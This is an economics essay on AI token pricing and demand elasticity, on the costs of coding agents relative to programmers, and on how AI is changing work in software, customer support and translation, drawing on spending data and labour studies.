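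Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens in August and early September went to models costing under $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models costing $5 or more.

OpenRouter put the price elasticity at 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. The last figure is much closer to one than to zero, although Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero. An elasticity of one means that spending stays flat as prices fall.

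The decline from 5.5 to 1.2 may not mean that customers became less sensitive to price. Suppose token use grows by 30% a month whatever happens to prices, because more people are using agents. The next table shows the elasticity someone would calculate by comparing that growth with the change in price:

| | Price falls 5% | Price falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in tokens | 30% | 30% |
| Change in spending | +24% | +4% |
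| Apparent elasticity | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The true elasticity is zero in both columns because these customers ignore the price. The apparent elasticity drops only because prices fall faster in the second column. If OpenRouter's measure compares growth with price changes in this way, the faster price cuts of the summer and autumn would have lowered it even if customers' behaviour hadn't changed.

### Does a 1% price cut bring 4.3% more tokens?

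The same problem affects a figure in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) that sounds widely applicable. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, writes that a 1% fall in price brings 4.3% more tokens on Ramp and 6.8% more on OpenRouter. The Ramp figure comes from comparing an 11.1-fold rise in tokens with a 43% fall in price, which is consistent with an elasticity of 4.3.

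The published figures are inconsistent, though. If tokens rose 11.1-fold and the price fell to 57% of its old level, spending should have risen 6.3-fold, but Tunguz gives 4.7-fold. Similarly, from January 2025 to November 2026, tokens rose 85-fold and the price fell to 46% of its starting level, which implies a 39-fold rise in spending, but the published rise is 29-fold. Perhaps the price series covers different purchases from the spending series, or averages them differently. Dividing the 4.7-fold rise in spending by the 11.1-fold rise in tokens gives a 58% fall in price and an elasticity of 2.8.

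That is still too high, because it assumes token use would not have grown without the price fall. Over the same period, models became good enough to do more kinds of work, and many companies started using AI for the first time. The table shows how the result changes if some of the 11.1-fold growth would have happened at constant prices.

| Growth in tokens at constant prices | Elasticity if the price fell 43% | Elasticity if the price fell 58% |
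|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 9-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Nobody knows which row is right, but usage on OpenRouter is a clue. Weekly tokens on OpenRouter tripled in the six months to February 2026, before the big price cuts, a pace of about ninefold a year. That growth includes customers who moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere and some effect of earlier price falls.

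Ramp's October figures test this more directly. With an elasticity of 4.3, a 21% fall in price would have multiplied tokens by about 2.8 and more than doubled spending, but spending rose only 1.65%. Companies can take longer than a month to respond, but the gap is too big for 4.3 to be useful in predicting the effect of the next price cut.

### Fixed budgets and hiring

Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, argues that cheaper tokens raise use without raising revenue. He gives the example of a bank with $2 million approved for AI contract review. If the price of tokens falls tenfold, the bank can review ten times as many contracts, but its head of operations would struggle to justify a bigger budget on the grounds that the product had got cheaper. The bank's spending stays at $2 million, so its price elasticity of demand is exactly one, at least until it sets its next budget. Many companies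 set budgets once a year, so part of their response to the 2026 price cuts may come in 2027.

Dubach acknowledges that developers may use cheap tokens to build agents that call a model hundreds of times per task, which could make demand rise faster than prices fall. He thinks spending will catch up with the industry's investment only if AI companies can win money that businesses now spend on labour. Bain's analysts expect a similar shift, with tokens making up 30% of companies' operating costs and staff 70%.

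Ramp's data don't yet show companies cutting staff to pay for AI. Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs matched spending to employment records for more than 21,000 American firms (Kharazian 2026, *Does AI eliminate jobs?*). Firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10%, and their hiring included entry-level jobs. This doesn't establish that AI caused the hiring, because a company that has just raised money or won new customers is likely to hire people and buy AI at the same time.

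### Sales that card data miss

It is also possible that total spending kept growing and Ramp missed it. Tunguz notes that corporate card data leave out direct contracts with AI companies and purchases through the big cloud providers, which bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. A company whose spending grows enough that it switches from a corporate card to a contract might look as if it had stopped spending.

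Anthropic's revenue seems to support this. According to Tunguz, it was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 13.6 times as much as a year earlier. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter, about 47% more than in the second.

But those results are compatible with flat spending in August and September. If a company's sales grow by 22% a month from April to July and then stop growing, its third-quarter sales will still be 47% higher than its second-quarter sales. Anthropic's fourth-quarter results will be a better test, because a plateau that began in August would mean little or no growth that quarter. Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September.

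Tunguz also infers an elasticity well above one from Anthropic's sales growth, which jumped from 48% to 132% a quarter after Claude Opus 4.5 cut the cost per task in November 2025. But Opus 4.5 was a better model too, so the jump can't be attributed to price alone.

The other source on large customers is YipitData, a market research company whose panel covers about $20 billion a year of spending with cloud providers. Using this panel and OpenRouter data, it found that effective token prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May 2026. This was before the large cuts, when prices on Ramp and Silicon Data's index were also near their peaks, so the finding doesn't show whether big customers' spending held up afterwards.

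### What happened with lighting

Artificial light is an older example of use growing as the price fell. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, estimated that the price of light in the United Kingdom in 2000 was less than 1/3,000 of its 1800 level, while use per person was 6,500 times higher. Spending per person therefore roughly doubled after inflation. Income per person rose 15-fold, so the share of income spent on light fell by about 85%.

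Comparing the growth in the use of light with the fall in its price, as Tunguz does for tokens, gives an elasticity of about 1.1 over the two centuries. As with tokens, this attributes to price some growth that had other causes, since richer people buy more light at any price. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* (2012), Fouquet and Pearson estimated the effects of income and price separately and allowed both to change over time. They found that the price elasticity rose to about 1.7 between the 1840s and the 1890s, then fell below one in the twentieth century.

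At a price elasticity of 1.7, halving the price of light raised spending on it by about 62%. Gas and, later, paraffin lamps let families light rooms that had been dark and stay up later. Once most homes, streets and workplaces had enough light, lower prices added little demand, much as cheaper cloth eventually stopped adding jobs for weavers.

The lighting figures also show that a low elasticity doesn't always mean a market is saturated. Elasticity was lower before the 1840s than later in the century, when many more households could get gas. AI spending may also be at different stages in different departments and firms. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and their spending has fallen from its summer highs even as their use has grown. Customer support and operations teams' share of that spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.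 The median firm still spends $16 a month per employee.

Most AI use still depends on people being at work. Kharazian (2026) reports in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its share of ordinary card transactions. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday's share would be about 14%, or one seventh. As long as employees have to start and supervise most of the work, their time limits how many more tokens a company can use when the price falls.

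## Coding agents and programmers

Engineering teams spend more on AI than any other department that Ramp can identify. Programmers give agents jobs that take hundreds of steps, such as finding a bug in a large program, changing the code and running tests until they pass. Token use grows much faster than the number of steps, so the cost of a long job depends mostly on the price of cached input.

### Why long runs use so many tokens

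An agent rereads its whole history at every step. If each step adds *s* tokens, an agent that takes *n* steps rereads *s* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens in total, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the rereading.

Suppose each step adds 1,500 tokens of new input and 500 of output. Over 200 steps the agent reads 300,000 new tokens, writes 100,000 and rereads 39.8 million. Rereading makes up 99% of all the tokens, at the top of the range Woolf gives for coding agents.

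The table uses the prices of Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Both cost $10 for input and $50 for output, but cached input costs $1 with Fable 5 and 25 cents with Fable 5.1. The table leaves out the fee for storing text in the cache.

| Steps | Tokens reread | Cost without caching | Cached input at $1 | Cached input at 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 million | $4.60 | $1.18 | $0.90 |
| 50 | 2.5 million | $26.50 | $4.45 | $2.61 |
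| 200 | 39.8 million | $406.00 | $47.80 | $17.95 |
| 500 | 249.5 million | $2,515.00 | $269.50 | $82.38 |

The cut in the cached price saves 24% on a 20-step job, 62% on a 200-step job and 69% on a 500-step job. Woolf's estimate of 70 to 75% is about right for very long runs but far too high for short ones. Long runs also became cheaper on OpenAI's models, with the 200-step job costing $24.40 on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and $5.58 on GPT-6.1 Sol at the end of September.

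These savings depend on the cache holding the text an agent needs, which Woolf says it does 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the company running the model. When a cached token costs a twentieth of the normal input price and the cache misses 5% of the time, the misses cost about as much as all the cached reading. On Claude Opus 5.5, a 5% miss rate would raise the cost of the 200-step job from $11.16 to $18.72.

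An agent can also reread less by summarising its history and continuing from the summary. Splitting the 200-step job into two runs of 100 steps would halve the rereading, though the summary might leave out a detail the agent needs later.

### An agent's bill and a programmer's hours

A company can give a task to an agent first and to a programmer if the agent fails. The expected cost is then

tokens + review + chance of failure × cost of the programmer doing it

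EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its own agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

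A task that would take a programmer three hours at $150 an hour would cost $450. The agent makes one 200-step attempt, which costs $48 at GPT-6 Astra's prices, and a programmer spends half an hour reviewing it whether or not it worked.

| Success rate | Tokens | Review | Redoing failures | Expected cost | Saving against $450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% (two to four hours, March) | $48 | $75 | $347 | $470 | −$20 |
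| 25% (serving code) | $48 | $75 | $338 | $461 | −$11 |
| 46% (two to four hours, October) | $48 | $75 | $243 | $366 | $84 |
| 79% (monitoring) | $48 | $75 | $95 | $218 | $232 |

The agent breaks even at a 27% success rate, which is the cost of tokens and review divided by the cost of the programmer. If review took an hour, it would break even at 44%. The improvement between March and October is worth $104 a task. Switching to GPT-6.1 Sol would save $42, but only if it succeeded as often.

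Token prices matter more where programmers earn less. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, or $64 an hour before benefits. At that wage, the break-even rate is 42% at Astra's token cost and 20% at GPT-6.1 Sol's.

OpenAI's success rates may not hold at other companies. Its researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and probably choose ones they expect to work. According to OpenAI's September report on its research, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months also needed a person to step in at least once. On the other hand, a failed attempt often leaves code that a person can finish in less than three hours.

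### When people become the cheaper option

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Two prolific contributors told METR that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

METR then had six agents try to beat a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their improvements disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thought only about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

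METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. The horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. At METR's rate, $3,000 of human work buys a 1.2% improvement, or about one second off an 86-second training run.

Running the agent again for another $3,000 wouldn't necessarily gain another second. METR thinks agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly use up the easy ones, while people keep finding others. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free tokens would have cut those bills by 30% at most.

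METR calls its setup inefficient and its estimate of human effort highly uncertain. The contest is an unusually hard test because experts had already improved the program many times. Ordinary software has more easy fixes left, so agents may stay cheaper than people for longer there.

### Agent use at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices. In mid-August it was just over $600, and one researcher in ten used more than $7,000 a day. The rise fits Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

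Over 21 working days, $2,400 a day comes to about $50,000 a month, roughly five times what the top 1% of firms in Ramp's data spend per employee. It is also twice the cost of a programmer at $150 an hour. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. If computing costs are half the list price, the researcher's use costs the company $1,200 a day.

Much of this use comes from running several agents at once. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also found that the median user's output tokens rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 27-fold in engineering between November 2025 and June 2026.

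The output of programmers using coding agents is harder to measure. Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It asked language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed included more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

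OpenAI also says its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The increase isn't all due to agents, since the company also had far more computing power by then. Very few of the agents' tokens went to high-level planning, and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues review before adding it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their pull requests within a year by using AI. The company did not limit token use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

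Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 109% rise. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use.

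The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The heaviest users' output roughly tripled and the lightest users gained nothing, but that may be because more productive developers use more AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted the tools, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

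The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers don't appear to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain. With AI, output rose 44% in newer parts of the code, compared with 12% in parts created before 2022, where the researchers couldn't rule out that AI had no effect.

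Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. If AI raised output by 46%, it added 14 of each developer's 44 monthly pull requests, and each of those 14 cost about $61 in tokens. At $150 an hour, that is less than 25 minutes of a programmer's time. But spending per pull request rose more than tenfold over those nine months, so the later tokens added much less output per dollar than the early ones.

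### Who reviews the extra code

The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%.

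He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that the company later reversed. This is reassuring but limited evidence, since a company reverses a change only when someone notices a serious problem with it. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later.

The pattern is less clear in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so a few very active contributors probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for people who submit work from many agents, the review rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such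 agents were in use.

Scientific American reports that engineers end up helping colleagues who have used AI to build incomplete software, and that low-quality AI submissions take up the time of the main developers of some open-source projects. A company that counts only the hours AI saves the code's author would miss this extra work.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar one in the same week a year earlier, because someone who seemed not to use AI in the current year might be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

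| Measure | Rise after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3-fold |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8-fold |
| Pull requests | 2.5-fold |
| Projects worked on | 1.5-fold |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3-fold |

The gain shrinks at each stage because someone still has to decide what to build, check that the pieces work together and take responsibility for releasing them. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. This measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below one means extra code is worth little without extra human work.

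In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human work stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and writing 2.8 times as much code raises it by 24%. Output never rises by more than 26%, however much code the agents write. Making tokens cheaper beyond this point adds very little, but automating some of the checking or employing more reviewers could add a lot. The limit would also rise if agents wrote code that needed less checking.

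The study also tracked four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. More new apps had appeared since mid-2025, with a sharp increase on Apple's store, but total use of apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. A larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need longer to discover them.

These measures leave out the large amount of software that companies write for their own use and never publish. An agent that automates a firm's invoices, for example, could be valuable without adding a public release. The 30% rise is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI has increased the value of all software, but it does show why lines of code shouldn't be used for that purpose.

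### Programmers' jobs and pay

If each programmer produces 46% more, an employer needs 46% more work worth doing to keep the same number employed, much as Bessen found with weavers. Companies probably have long lists of software they want. But the stages that limit output, such as review and deciding what to build, need experienced people, so overall demand for programmers could hold up while demand for beginners falls.

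*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records of millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak, while employment of older developers held steady or grew. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell 13% relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. Pay changed much less, which suggests that employers responded mainly by hiring fewer beginners.

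Other things happened to the software industry at the same time. Job advertisements for software developers on the site Indeed peaked in early 2022, at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, and were already falling when ChatGPT came out that November. Many technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then found they had too many staff. The US Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% by the middle of 2023, which made it harder for unprofitable companies to raise money. From 2022, American tax rules also made companies spread the deduction for software development over several years instead of taking it at once. In July 2025, Congress reversed this for work done in the United States.

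The payroll study addresses some of these explanations by comparing workers within the same company in the same month, so a company-wide hiring freeze caused by high interest rates doesn't affect the result. But a company that hired too many young programmers in 2021, and the right number of young accountants, would show a gap between the two groups even if AI had no effect. The same pattern appears when technology companies are excluded. That strengthens the case that AI is affecting exposed jobs in general, but it is weaker evidence about programmers, many of whom work at the excluded companies.

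*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, with official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Ramp's finding that American firms adopting AI also hired more people, including beginners, similarly suggests that AI has not reduced employment, although growing firms may be more likely to adopt it.

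All this evidence reflects the effects of chatbots and autocomplete more than those of agents. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose fastest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and reached about 90% by April 2026. The payroll figures above end four months before that release. If agents that can finish a three-hour task on their own reduce the hiring of junior programmers, most of the effect would come after the period those figures cover.

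Fewer beginners now could also mean fewer experienced reviewers in ten years, because programmers learn to judge code partly by writing it. Scientific American describes research suggesting that junior developers who rely too heavily on AI may have more trouble understanding the code they produce. Training a beginner is expensive, and the beginner can then leave for another employer, so even a company that wants experienced reviewers in 2036 has a reason to let its competitors train them.

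## Customer support and translation

Programmers are expensive, so a coding agent can use a lot of tokens and still cost less than the person it replaces. Support agents and translators earn much less per task, but their work also takes far fewer tokens. Whether AI is cheaper in these jobs depends mostly on costs other than tokens.

### Which visual tasks were worth automating

The best-known attempt to compare machine costs with wages across a whole economy concerns computer vision. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) used the US Department of Labor's job descriptions to identify 414 tasks in American businesses that involve looking at things, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew the work how accurate a worker has to be to keep the job. They then estimated the cost of building a vision system that accurate and running it for five years,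 and compared it with five years of pay for the time workers spend on the task.

The study's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, or $65,000 over five years with future savings discounted at 5% a year. By the study's estimates, engineers would cost about $2.9 million over the same period. The bakery would need around 220 bakers for the savings to cover that. Running the finished model would cost about $240 a year, so free computing would hardly change the decision.

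Most companies are in the bakery's position. Automation paid for tasks that made up 23% of the pay for visual work, or 0.4% of all pay in American businesses outside farming. The share varies a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of pay for visual tasks worth automating |
|---|---|
| Each company builds its own system | 23% |
| The system is worth twice as much as the worker | 30% |
| Data and computing are free, and a small team builds the system | 49% |
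| One system serves the whole economy | 88% |

The share of pay for visual tasks that is worth automating grows slowly as costs fall, because the remaining tasks involve fewer workers, fewer hours or lower pay. Svanberg and colleagues expected it to reach about half by 2026 if the cost of a system halved every year, so a 16-fold fall in cost would only about double it. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042.

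*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer study that shares several researchers with the first, considers companies that can automate part of a task. The last few points of accuracy are the most expensive, so the cheapest choice is often to accept lower accuracy from the AI and have people do the rest. At the level of single companies, about 11% of the pay for visual tasks was worth replacing, mostly through partial automation. Li and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to language models, but their numbers come from visual tasks.

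Language models remove much of the cost that stopped the bakery, because a company can rent a general model by the token instead of building its own. This arrangement is closer to the 88% row of the table than to the 23% row, although someone still has to connect the model to the company's systems.

Several studies have compared token costs with human pay for particular tasks. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) puts the cost of a human review of a request for time on a scientific instrument at $54.90, and the cost of a model's comparison of two requests at less than half a cent. Having the model compare every pair among 70 requests would cost $11, while one human review of each would cost $3,843. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on tasks like those that researchers pay people to do online. The best model got 82.5% right for under 25 cents a task,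 and a small Google model got 78% right for 3 cents.

A low price doesn't help if the work isn't good enough. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of long office jobs, every AI agent was much cheaper than the human workers but scored considerably lower. Agents lost marks for unwanted changes to a document, which an employer would have to find and undo.

### What a support conversation costs

Suppose an AI assistant sends a customer ten replies. For each one, it reads 5,000 tokens of instructions, company policy and earlier messages and writes 300 tokens, including its reasoning. The conversation uses 50,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The table uses OpenAI's list prices from autumn 2026, without caching. The last column assumes the assistant resolves two in three conversations and the seller bears the cost of the failures.

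| Model | Tokens per conversation | Tokens per resolved case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.65 cents | 1 cent |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13 cents | 20 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65 cents | 98 cents |

Intercom, which sells customer support software, launched its AI agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolved case and still charged that in 2025. At that price, tokens would make up 1% of what the customer pays if the agent ran on Luna and 20% if it ran on Sol. The rest pays for connecting the agent to each customer's systems, for engineers and sales staff, and for profit. In 2023 the tokens for the same case would have cost $1.68 at GPT-4's list price, so an agent sold at 99 cents had to use far fewer tokens or a cheaper model, or lose money.

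The cost of a human agent depends on how long each conversation takes, and the best-known figures come from Klarna, a Swedish payments company. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* gives the company's results for the first month of its OpenAI-based assistant, in early 2024. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

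If each conversation had taken 11 minutes of an agent's time, 2.3 million of them would have needed about 2,500 agents. 700 agents could spend about three minutes on each conversation. Support staff often handle several chats at once, and customers spend some of the 11 minutes waiting, so three minutes is probably closer to the time an agent spends on each one.

| Who handles the conversation | Three minutes of labour | 11 minutes of labour |
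|---|---|---|
| Swedish freelancer at $41 an hour | $2.06 | $7.55 |
| American employee at $30 an hour | $1.50 | $5.50 |
| Outsourced agent in a low-wage country at $8 an hour | $0.40 | $1.47 |

The Swedish rate is the starting pay Fortune (2025) reported for Klarna's new freelance agents, presumably per hour. The American rate is the median wage of customer service representatives in 2024, $20.59 according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, plus benefits in the proportion Svanberg and colleagues use. The $8 rate is an assumption for a country such as the Philippines.

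At 99 cents a case, the AI agent is cheaper than the American employee at either conversation length. It is cheaper than the outsourced agent only if each conversation takes more than about seven and a half minutes of labour. Free tokens would hardly change this for an assistant running on Luna, since they would save the software company only a cent a case. A cut in the price the company charges would change the comparison much more.

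A large company can avoid the 99-cent price by building its own assistant. In Svanberg and colleagues' cheapest scenario, a small engineering team sets up a system for $165,000 and maintains it for about $123,000 a year. If such a team were enough for a support assistant running on Luna, the company would need about 160,000 resolved cases a year to beat the 99-cent price over five years. Klarna's assistant had more conversations than that in three days.

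### What happened at Klarna

In May 2025 Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, which many reports took as an admission that its chatbot had failed. The pilot started with two freelancers, who could work from anywhere in Sweden and choose their own hours. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski wanted customers to know they could always reach a person. Klarna hoped freelancers would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

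CX Dive reported at the time that Klarna's chatbot still handled two-thirds of enquiries, the same share as in its first month, and that repeat problems were down 25%. By early 2026 it was doing the work of more than 850 agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Wilson (2026), in *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap*, describes the company's approach that July as automating common, repetitive enquiries while making sure that customers with complex or sensitive problems can reach a person.

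Nearly all these numbers come from Klarna, which was preparing to sell its shares until September 2025 and so had reason to present its AI well. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, wrote that it recited the help pages and quickly passed him on to a person. Such a conversation saves the company some labour, but less than one the bot handles alone.

The price of a given level of AI performance fell many-fold between February 2024 and May 2025, but the assistant's share of enquiries stayed at two-thirds, so cost probably wasn't why people still handled the other third. Some customers have problems that need judgement or access the assistant doesn't have, and others ask for a person.

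Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls. Its staff union said that calls were rising, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. A company that cuts staff before it knows how many calls its bot resolves risks having to hire them back.

### AI as an aid to support agents

AI can also help human support agents. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large software company, most of them in the Philippines. The company gave them a tool that suggested replies during customer chats. Because it introduced the tool to different teams at different times, the researchers could compare agents who had it with similar agents who did not have it yet.

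Agents with the tool resolved 15% more cases an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, about a third in the first version of the study, while the most experienced became slightly faster with a small drop in quality. The researchers think the tool learned from the best agents' conversations and passed their methods on to beginners. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

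A 15% productivity gain means 13% less labour per case. For the $8-an-hour agent, that saves 5 cents on a three-minute conversation, several times what the suggestions would cost in tokens on a model like Luna. The tool is therefore worth its token cost even where wages are lowest. If the number of cases stays the same, the company needs 13% fewer agent-hours. The study measured how fast agents worked but didn't track how many the company later employed.

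### Translators after free machine translation

Google Translate has been free to the public since 2006, so translation shows what happens when the price of machine work falls to zero. The effect on jobs was small at first. The number of interpreters and translators in the United States kept rising steeply until about 2010 and then grew very slowly, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

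That was the year Google released Translate as a phone app. In a 2025 study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew less where people used the service more. Areas that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, which is something that influences use of the service but shouldn't affect translators' jobs by any other route. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

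Frey estimates the shortfall at about 28,000 jobs between 2010 and 2023 in *AI and the Need for Translations and Foreign Language Skills*. The country had fewer than 80,000 interpreters and translators in 2023, so there might have been over a third more of them without the app. Employers in areas where the app was heavily used also advertised fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, though the drop was smaller in IT and engineering.

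Better machine translation also reduced demand for human translators, separately from any effect of price. In 2016 and 2017 Google moved Translate to neural networks, some languages before others. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?* used this change to study a large freelancing website. Human translation jobs dropped considerably in the languages the new system covered, and routine texts were affected more than creative ones. Translate was free before and after the change, so the drop must be due to better quality.

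After ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in two years, according to the Financial Times, which cites an index from the Oxford Internet Institute. Other freelance work declined too. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a study in which advertisements for writing and coding jobs that AI could do fell 21% relative to those for manual jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that freelance writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less.

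Employed translators were affected later than freelancers. In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs hadn't happened and that translation was proving hard to automate fully. By 2026, translators' share of American employment was almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay had fallen below the average for the whole economy.

### Checking the machine for less pay

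Many translators now correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, and agencies pay them less for it. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the Financial Times that one agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to this system. Another translator said that agencies handling legal, financial and academic texts had roughly halved their rates per word.

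A 45-minute episode therefore went from $225 to $67.50. If a model reads 8,000 tokens of script and writes 20,000, including its reasoning, the translation costs about a cent on Luna and about $1.08 on Astra. Even with Astra, the most expensive of these models, the agency would spend over 60 times as much on the person who checks the translation as on the model.

To keep the same hourly income, Čermoch would have to work more than three times as fast as before. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, says thoroughly checking a machine translation is two or three times harder than translating, because the checker has to study both the original and the machine's version. A translator whose rate per word is halved but who works one and a half times as fast would earn a quarter less per hour.

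Some experienced translators refuse this work, and less skilled people take their place. Some companies have begun to drop the human check. ELIA, an association of language companies, described a 2025 survey of the European language industry in which most respondents blamed AI and machine translation for lower rates and quality. Translation buyers were more neutral and said the tools helped them meet their organisations' requirements.

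### How much more people translate

Google said in 2016 that its service was translating more than 100 billion words a day. That would take 40 million professional translators, each translating 2,500 words a day. Almost all of this was text nobody would have paid a person to translate, such as menus, messages and web pages that someone wanted to skim.

Spending on professional services grew much more slowly. Frey puts US translation industry revenue at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, a rise of 10%. American consumer prices rose about 18% over the same period, so revenue fell by about 6% after inflation. The research firm Nimdzi's figures in the *2026 Annual Global Market Report* cover language services worldwide, including interpreting, and show growth from $50.0 billion in 2018 to $71.7 billion in 2024, or about 15% after American inflation.

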